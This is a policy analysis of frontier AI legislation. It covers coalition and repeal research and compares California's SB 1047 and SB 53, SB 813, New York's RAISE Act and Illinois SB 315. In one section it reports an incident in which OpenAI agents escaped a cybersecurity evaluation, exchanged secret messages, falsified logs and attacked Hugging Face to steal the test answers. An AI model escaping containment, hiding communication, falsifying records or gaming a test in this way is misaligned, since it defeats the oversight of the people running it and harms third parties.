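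Cohen and colleagues studied 1,914 climate bills that the California State Assembly considered between 2001 and 2020. They used the lists of letter writers that committee staff print in their analyses, the same kind of list that shows who supported SB 53. Bills with a more diverse set of letter writers were more likely to clear committee, even after allowing for professional lobbying and conditions such as drought. The link was strongest when well-established groups lobbied little or not at all. The diversity index also rises with the number of letter writers, so it doesn't fully separate a coalition's breadth from its size.

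In the sample, 41 percent of bills failed in Assembly committees, 1 percent passed committee but never reached the floor, and 2 percent lost a floor vote. A coalition that formed only in time for the floor vote would have been too late for most of the bills that died in the Assembly. The figures don't cover the Senate or the governor, who vetoed SB 1047.

Junk studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that many advocates were working on, but worse on issues with little lobbying. Diverse partners find it harder to cooperate, and Junk argues that outside pressure gives them a reason to overcome this. Junk's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

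Frontier AI bills now attract heavy lobbying, so a diverse coalition should help them. It might not help a small technical amendment, whose advocates could do better with two or three close allies than with a broad alliance that has to agree on every letter it sends.

*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, a study of public comments on federal agency rules between 2004 and 2014, gives some further support. It examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Joining a coalition did not by itself predict whether their joint proposals had influence, but the members' diversity and the coalition's money did.

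There is also some evidence for the opposite strategy, reducing opposition. Cohen and colleagues describe research by Butler and Miller on more than 26,000 bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Bills were less likely to clear committee when at least half of the participating lobbyists opposed them, even if others were in favour. If opposition itself lowers a bill's chances, a sponsor may gain more by amending the bill until some lobbyists drop their opposition than by recruiting new supporters. But lobbyists tend to oppose bills that would have struggled anyway.

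None of these studies compares different coalitions behind the same bill text, so part of the apparent effect of a diverse coalition may come from a milder bill.

### Repeal and amendment after enactment

Research on which laws last is scarcer and mostly concerns federal law. It usually relies on event-history analysis, which follows each law year by year until the event being studied occurs or the study ends. This lets researchers include laws still in force, whose lifespan is not yet known.

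Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell used the method in *After Enactment* (2010) to study how long federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 survived. Programmes were in more danger when the party make-up of the current Congress differed more from that of the Congress that had created them. The enacting majority therefore mattered mainly in relation to its successors, and an election could put a programme at greater risk even if the programme itself had not changed.

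Their measure describes the whole Congress, not the vote on each programme, so two programmes from the same year count as having the same political origins even if one passed unanimously and the other by a single vote. The result therefore can't show that broad support for a particular law protects it.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major federal laws lasted before Congress amended them. Congress was quicker to amend laws that had passed under divided government, had drawn more opposing votes, or were longer and more complex.

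These findings partly support both strategies. Laws that drew fewer opposing votes tended to be more stable, which favors broad coalitions, but so did shorter laws, which favors narrow bills. The finding about divided government complicates the case for broad coalitions, because laws passed under divided government usually need votes from both parties. Such laws may contain compromises that neither side likes, giving both a reason to reopen them. An amended law also hasn't necessarily failed, since Congress can amend a law to strengthen it.

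Jordan Ragusa studied outright repeal, first for landmark laws between 1951 and 2006 and later, with Nathaniel Birkhead, over a much longer period. In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), they concluded that repeal is most likely when the majority party is united and has recently regained power after a long time in the minority. In their explanation, repeal depends much more on the later majority than on the coalition that passed the law.

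If these findings carry over to the states, a change of party control threatens an AI law more than a narrow original vote does. That danger is small in California, where Democrats have controlled both chambers for decades. But Congress can preempt state AI laws, a risk the federal programmes in these studies didn't face, and none of the studies counts court orders, delayed start dates or weak enforcement. They also don't measure whether businesses and other groups have invested in the new rules, which Patashnik thought mattered most.

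AI laws are too few and too recent for the same kind of analysis. If ten laws each had a 10 percent chance of repeal in their first year, the chance that all ten survived would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance of repeal, it would be about 82 percent. A year without repeals would be unsurprising in either case, so it would be weak evidence about which kind of law is less likely to be repealed.

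### How many AI bills become law

States have enacted many more AI laws than Congress has. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of state laws at one in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. For 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures reported AI bills in all 50 states and around 100 measures adopted or enacted in 38 of them.

Counts like these depend on what qualifies as an AI bill. A law that sets up a committee to study AI can count the same as one that fines developers. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 such bills in the 2025 sessions, of which about 20 had become law or cleared their legislatures.

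The rate in Congress is lower, at 2.5 percent. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, a paper mainly about whether language models can predict policy, counts 14 enactments among 558 AI bills. The researchers searched the official status records of 82,967 bills, from the Congress that began in 2015 to the present one, and picked out the 558 whose titles matched terms for AI.

This rate covers only Congress, and it counts any bill with AI in its title, not just safety bills, whether the bill would restrict the technology, fund it or order a report about it. The search missed AI clauses inside larger bills, such as the yearly defence bill, and many smaller proposals become law that way. The present Congress runs until January 2027, so some of the bills counted as not enacted could still pass.

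The same paper shows how much the passage rate can depend on the sample. To test prediction, it used 99 bills with final outcomes, drawn from various governments, and 38 of them had passed. The difference between 2.5 and 38 percent comes from which bills the researchers chose and which governments considered them, and it doesn't measure how persuasive the bills were.

The researchers then asked language models to predict which of the 99 bills had passed. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills, so guessing would score 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. Models given the bill's text scored lower, at 0.80. Adding a dated record of earlier events raised their score to 0.89, although 64 percent of the bills had no such record.

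This shows that where a legislator introduces a bill can matter more than what is in it. It doesn't show that content is irrelevant, because a model that processes text poorly might miss an effect of scope. A comparison between a narrow state law that passed and a broad federal bill that failed may mostly reflect the difference between a state legislature and Congress.

Few researchers have run regressions on state AI laws. Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues did, and found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. The committees may have helped by giving legislators expertise and recommendations, or states that already wanted to regulate may have set up committees as a first step. The finding compares states, so it can't show whether a narrower bill would have done better in the same state.

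### The missing measure of scope

None of these studies directly measures a bill's coverage, subject range and stringency. Maltzman and Shipan come closest by using length and complexity, but these are poor substitutes because a short bill can ban a technology outright and a long one can consist mostly of exemptions.

A better study would score all three parts of scope, using each bill's text as introduced. Legislators repeatedly amend bills that advance, while bills that die in committee often keep their original text. If amendments usually soften a bill, a comparison of final texts alone would show that successful bills were milder, even if every bill had started out equally strict and the softening had won no votes.

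## California's two frontier AI bills compared

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The bills share a state, author, governor and broad subject, so they come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair of AI bills. The comparison is still loose because much besides the text changed in that year.

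### What the two bills required

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | All developers of those models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must include set safeguards before training and release | Developer decides the content, publishes it and must follow it |
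| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the coverage | A new state board, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Coverage changed only a little. The compute threshold stayed the same, but SB 53 has no test of training cost, so its lightest duties cover slightly more developers than SB 1047 would have. Its heavier duties cover fewer, because they also depend on a revenue test. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a startup that spends $150 million on a training run above the threshold and earns $50 million a year. Under SB 53, that startup must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but its public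 report on a model need only give basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Few companies are likely to be in this position, since a firm that can afford such a run usually has large revenues or a rich parent company, and the revenue test counts affiliates. SB 1047 would also have regulated the operators of large computing clusters, which SB 53 does not.

The duties changed far more. SB 1047 prescribed particular safeguards, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In its September 2025 review of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must follow its framework, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

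The maximum fine fell by at least a factor of ten from SB 1047 to SB 53. For the cheapest training run SB 1047 covered, at $100 million, a developer could have been fined $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. For a $1 billion run, those fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation however much the model cost, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. But SB 1047 would have fined developers for models that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 fines them for missing documents, unreported incidents and broken commitments, even if nobody gets hurt.

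Much of the narrowing of SB 53 came late. The committee listed thirteen ways Wiener had narrowed the bill since its previous hearing there, "to address opposition concerns". Two reduced the number of developers or models covered, a third did so in part, and most of the others lightened the duties. Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally.

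### Whether SB 53 met Newsom's objections

Besides making the two complaints about breadth, Newsom asked in his veto message for evidence, adaptability and severe penalties. SB 53 met these requests very unevenly.

Newsom had warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 did worse on this point than the bill he had vetoed, because it kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test. In September 2025 Wiener also removed an earlier draft's coverage of models below the threshold. The trade associations then raised Newsom's objection to SB 53 in their joint letter, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They could quote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

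He had also objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of context, such as whether a system worked in "high-risk environments" or made critical decisions. SB 53 does too. A frontier model that suggests recipes is subject to the same duties as one that helps run a power grid. The objection is weaker against SB 53 only because publishing a document is a small burden, even for a model with trivial uses.

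Newsom wanted a law that could "keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 would have let a state board update its coverage by regulation. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final text only requires yearly recommendations to the legislature, starting in 2027. Newsom had also written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but the maximum fine is lower in SB 53 than in SB 1047.

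SB 53 did meet the request for a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. An expert group wrote a report, the bill followed part of it, and the law's incident reports should produce more evidence.

If Wiener had followed Newsom's veto message literally, he would have extended the bill to smaller models, based its duties on how models are used and kept the penalties high. The bill Newsom signed had most of the features he had criticised but imposed much lighter duties. Either the experts' report changed his view of those features, or they had mattered less to him than the burden on developers. Sponsors deciding what to change after a veto may learn more from who lobbied for it than from the governor's public reasons.

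### Which came first, the changes or the support

SB 1047 had many powerful opponents, including OpenAI's leaders and the trade associations that later objected to SB 53. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local. The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, including Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that also sponsored SB 53.

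SB 53's supporters were more varied. The committee's register included the state federation of labour unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups, privacy campaigners, the University of California, some small AI firms and many AI safety organisations. Nine business groups opposed the bill, but four said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended it.

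Some of these supporters stood to benefit from the bill. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, to be housed at the University of California if possible. Three of the consortium's fourteen seats go to labour organisations. This resembles logrolling, although SB 1047 also contained a CalCompute plan and Newsom vetoed that bill.

The order of events in 2025 gives some idea of whose support depended on the changes.

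| Date (2025) | Text of SB 53 | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | First version | Senate approves it, 37–0 |
| July 9 | Wiener adds transparency duties for the largest developers | |
| July 12 | | Trade associations send objections |
| September 5 | Wiener narrows the bill | |
| Within days | | Anthropic endorses it |
| September 11 | | Three trade associations remain opposed unless Wiener amends it further |
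| September 29 | Newsom signs | |

SB 53 was therefore expanded before it was narrowed. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented the July additions as the expert group's recommendations. The 37–0 vote came before those additions, so it doesn't measure support for the final text. The Senate's 32–1 vote on SB 1047 likewise came before the Assembly's amendments.

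Anthropic endorsed the bill after it had been narrowed. The Hill dates the endorsement to September, and in its letter to the committee, the company praised the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which were part of that month's changes. Similarly, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and after Wiener made many of them in August, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

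The register lagged behind the September amendments, so most of the unions, parents' groups and safety organisations had probably endorsed an earlier, stricter version of the bill. At least one sponsor, Encode, still supported it after the cuts. Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the law "a notable win" when Newsom signed it, according to Fortune (2025).

The trade associations changed their position least. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and then asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, lower penalties, weaker whistleblower rules and duties based on a model's risk. Narrowing the bill in September won over one important company and softened critics' tone, but did not bring general agreement.

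### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom had commissioned the expert report himself, from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and he would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on their advice. This explains well why the 2025 bill, SB 53, dealt with transparency and incident reports, but it explains the final text less well. The group had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, yet SB 53 lost its audits and gained a higher revenue threshold. If the report had been enough to secure Newsom's signature, Wiener would have had little reason to give up the audits.

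The lighter duties are a simpler explanation, and Newsom's decisions on two other bills in the autumn of 2025, both about companion chatbots, support it. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He signed the milder bill, SB 243, which requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both bills had already lost their audit clauses, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 review of AI auditing bills.

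The pattern also appears outside California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier bills across several states and finds that the most demanding ones made little headway while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. This comparison can't show that the modest bills passed because they were modest, since cautious sponsors may also be better at judging how much support a bill has.

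Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Anthropic's letter may have helped Newsom answer the charge that the bill would drive the industry out of the state. But the company's more hesitant approval had not saved SB 1047, and it endorsed SB 53 partly because that bill imposed lighter duties, so it is hard to give the endorsement much independent weight.

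The lack of a federal law can't explain the difference on its own, because Congress had not passed one in either year. Newsom wrote in the veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. But by 2025 the Trump administration and leading Republicans were pressing for a pause on state AI laws, which may have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor. SB 53 also lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the law as a "path toward harmonization with the federal government".

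Of the four explanations, the lighter duties fit the evidence best. The report probably mattered too, because it let Newsom present the bill as his own policy. Nobody can tell from these events whether he would have signed the July version, with its audits and $10 million fines.

### Whether Wiener gave up too much

Critics of SB 53 mostly object that nobody checks what the companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

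If enforcement relies on whistleblowers, the cuts to their protection matter more. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The law's special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude an engineer on another team who comes across a problem and an outside tester working under contract. California's general whistleblower law may still protect an employee who reports a legal violation.

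Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. Its main criticism is that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" rather than the verified compliance the principles call for. A transparency law is likely to score badly on such a test, so the result mainly restates the disagreement about what the law should have tried to do.

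In defense of the law, Anthropic argued in its letter that the leading developers already published safety policies, but that competition might tempt them to cut back. Requiring the policies by law stops a company from gaining an advantage by dropping them. On this view, the requirement can be useful even if every company already meets it when the law takes effect.

The other reply is about what the law may lead to. Brookings describes yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuing source of information for regulators, and the law as a template for other governments. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise call it a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for stronger policies. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents,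 and to build its capacity to evaluate models. Their group is well informed but not detached, because Cuéllar, who worked on the report, had helped to lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

If Newsom would have vetoed anything stricter than SB 53, the alternative was another year with no law, rather than the stricter law critics compare it with. Critics have a stronger case against individual cuts, such as the removal of whistleblower protections for contractors, because it is hard to believe that the whole bill depended on that one.

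### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The law faced its first serious test that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation.

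None of this had to be reported to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law's definitions make that answer understandable. A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
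- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

No injuries were reported, which rules out the categories that require injury. The deception category is the closest fit because of the falsified logs. It has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but that may not apply, since a test of hacking skill is not obviously such a test. The state could still conclude that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

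One of the September 2025 changes, which the San Francisco Public Press listed among the key issues in the law, had limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 might therefore have covered the attack. The deleted audit clause would have made no difference, since it would not have applied until 2030.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that the older bill would have started work on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent loss of control. Both claims are plausible, but Wiener wrote the bill and was then running for Congress, and Encode was one of its sponsors. Audits might also have missed the flaw that the agents used. The case for compulsory access is easier to make, since two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate the attack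 only with OpenAI's permission. They agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and looked at 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May.

There is little evidence of compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. From January 2027, the emergency services office and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. These summaries will give the first official figures on whether companies use the system.

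### The audit law of 2026

Newsom signed SB 813, a law on independent assessment of AI systems, on September 9, 2026, a month after the hearing. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* described the law as voluntary and the first of its kind in the nation.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the statute, which makes audits voluntary for developers. A state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

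SB 813 changed a great deal before its final version. In April 2025 it offered developers immunity from civil claims if a private body certified their models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). By June 2026 the bill no longer offered immunity, and it would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final text drops the commission and relies on an existing agency, advised by working groups.

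An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate by 31 to 7. The final version passed the Assembly by 67 to 6, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records, and the Senate by 37 to 0. The seven opposing votes may have disappeared because the bill had become milder, or because the final Senate vote came on August 30, weeks after the OpenAI attack became public, when a vote against AI safety had become harder to explain.

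### Whether the first law made later ones easier

Some evidence suggests that SB 53 prepared the way for further regulation. SB 813 defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the frameworks developers publish under SB 53 give auditors specific promises to check. The developers have also changed their positions. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to eventually become a legal requirement but wanted to develop it gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing, with power to block the release of dangerous models. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53.

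However, there are good reasons to doubt that SB 53 caused much of this. McNerney's bill was already before the Senate in the spring of 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. Amodei attributed the change to risks that were now "clearly here", and OpenAI's change came after its own agents had attacked another company. The legislature was also working on AI more broadly. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists measures that year on employers, advertisers, health care and chatbots, most of which did not stem from SB 53. Illinois required audits in its first frontier law, so a state can pass a strict law without first passing a modest one.

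The addition was small. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but two years after the veto California had only a process for recognising auditors, and no frontier developer has to hire them. The process may still prove useful. In a letter opposing AB 1405, trade associations had described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", and the committee thought this might be why audit mandates kept failing. If the two new laws build up the field, that obstacle will shrink, and auditing firms will have a commercial reason to support a mandate. Patashnik thought this kind of investment protected reforms, but it won't exist here until well after 2028.

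There is a little support here for Masley's worry that one law can use up the demand for another. When Mission Local asked about the veto after the attack, Newsom's spokesperson answered that the question ignored that the governor had signed SB 53. But state lawmakers have continued to seek AI legislation. On December 7, 2026, they introduced a package that would temporarily ban work on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, reviving an idea from SB 1047, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bonta has also joined a state senator in proposing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if these bills pass, a different governor will decide whether to sign them.

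## New York and Illinois: the same model law with different additions

New York and Illinois followed California with frontier AI laws that reuse much of SB 53's text. In New York, the governor weakened a stricter bill until its wording nearly matched California's, and legislators then got some of the lost provisions restored. Illinois started from California's wording and added yearly outside audits, which Wiener had dropped from SB 53.

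### The RAISE Act in New York's legislature

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores sent the leading developers two drafts before introducing the bill, and some gave detailed comments. He said some venture capital firms had declined to suggest changes and later paid to fight the bill.

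The legislature weakened the bill before it reached the governor. The version Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. The version that passed in June, printed under the same title, had neither provision. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) states that New York passed an audit requirement and then lost it in negotiations, but the June text contains no audit requirement.

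The fines changed too. The first version, from March, capped them at 5 percent of a developer's total spending on computation to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for repeat violations. The June version capped them at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Since 5 percent of $200 million is $10 million, the change raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced a first fine of up to $50 million under the March version and $10 million under the June one.

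The June text was still stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required appropriate safeguards. It also covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, whatever its revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company thought to be doing large training runs without selling anything.

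### Who lobbied in New York

Opposition came mainly from the technology industry. Eight organisations, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance, signed a joint letter against the bill. R Street Institute, another of the signatories, published it as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The AI Alliance (2025) objected on behalf of developers who release their models openly. The legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025, with votes from both parties.

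The industry then lobbied Governor Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and spent over $100,000 on online advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on such bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

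The supporters were more varied. Transformer lists labour groups, startups, investors and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and mentions a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, helped organise a letter to Hochul signed by more than 150 parents. The bill contained nothing specific to children, but the campaigners argued that legislators had waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The sponsors therefore gained these allies without adding subjects to the bill, which the usual account of logrolling would not predict.

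This broad coalition helped the bill in the legislature but did not protect its contents afterwards. Schattschneider would have expected this, since the industry lost a public vote and did better in private talks with one official.

### Hochul's rewrite and the final law

On December 9, 2025, Hochul sent the bill back with its text replaced by wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She then had ten days, not counting Sunday, to sign it, veto it or agree on amendments. The sponsors refused her text at first, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated that text as her best offer. The sponsors had some leverage because insiders thought she was unlikely to veto the bill outright after Newsom signed SB 53.

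Hochul signed the June text on December 19 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the entire earlier text.

| | New York, June 2025 text | New York, final law | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
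| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | None | Required |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Special whistleblower rules | None | None | Yes | Yes |
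| Safety plans required from | 90 days after signature | January 2027 | January 2026 | January 2028 |

Most of the amendments made the bill less strict, but the switch from computing costs to revenue as the test for coverage narrowed its reach. It removed the full duties from companies that train large models before they have much income, and from foreign developers with low revenue. The final law requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but it allows fines only against the large ones.

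The sponsors' best-known success was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted developers to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Under the final law, the 72 hours begin as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

However, the deadline now applies to fewer events. Under the June text, a critical failure of a model's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final law copies California's four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. California officials decided that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not have to be reported under those definitions. The June text might have covered the attack, but under the final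 New York law a developer could argue that it was not reportable.

The sponsors gained more from the new state office. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks' cybersecurity. Large developers must register their owners and contacts with the office and pay fees to cover its costs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, a power that California did not give its agency. The office could therefore make the law more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

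The sponsors also won small wording changes. Hochul's text would have required developers to explain how they "approach" various risks, while the final law requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle those risks. That wording may make a vague safety plan harder to defend, but nobody will know until the state challenges one.

The deal won over part of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called New York's alignment with California "a big step in the right direction". The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) also praised the alignment. They welcomed having similar rules in both states, not the particular duties.

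Leading the Future, the industry-backed spending network, still ran advertisements against Bores, the law's author, during his race for Congress. Tech Oversight Project names Greg Brockman, a leader of OpenAI, among the network's personal backers, although OpenAI welcomed the final law.

### Two Illinois bills with the same name

Illinois took up frontier AI after California and New York had acted. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed SB 3312 in February 2026. The bill's official summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), describes provisions similar to those in SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and a plan for a public computing cluster, here called ILCompute. The summary does not mention audits. The bill went to a Senate committee on AI and social media and never left it.

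In May, Edly-Allen put a new act of the same name into SB 315, a dormant placeholder bill from 2025. This version required audits and left out ILCompute. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that she filed the first amendment on May 11, the Senate approved the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House approved it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

SB 3312 and SB 315 are better understood as one campaign that changed its text and bill number than as a milder bill that failed and a stricter one that succeeded. SB 3312 lapsed on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, because its sponsor no longer needed it. Seven of its ten co-sponsors also signed on to SB 315. SB 315 was a placeholder bill that had already cleared a committee in 2025, so it was closer to a final vote.

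Illinois sponsors made SB 315 stricter than its predecessor but narrower in subject, since they dropped the public computing cluster. Leaving it out may have helped the bill, because a cluster costs the state money and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over audits

SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and how their reports are published. Illinois, like California but unlike New York, also requires large developers to let employees report safety concerns anonymously within the company.

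TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected most publicly. Its representative Ninia Linero told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill, arguing that audits were premature. After the House vote, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued similarly that nobody yet had the infrastructure for credible audits.

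Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, disagreed, pointing to small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights added that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage more firms to enter the field. The delay answers much of the objection about capacity but less of the objection about standards, because auditors without agreed standards may reach different verdicts on the same company.

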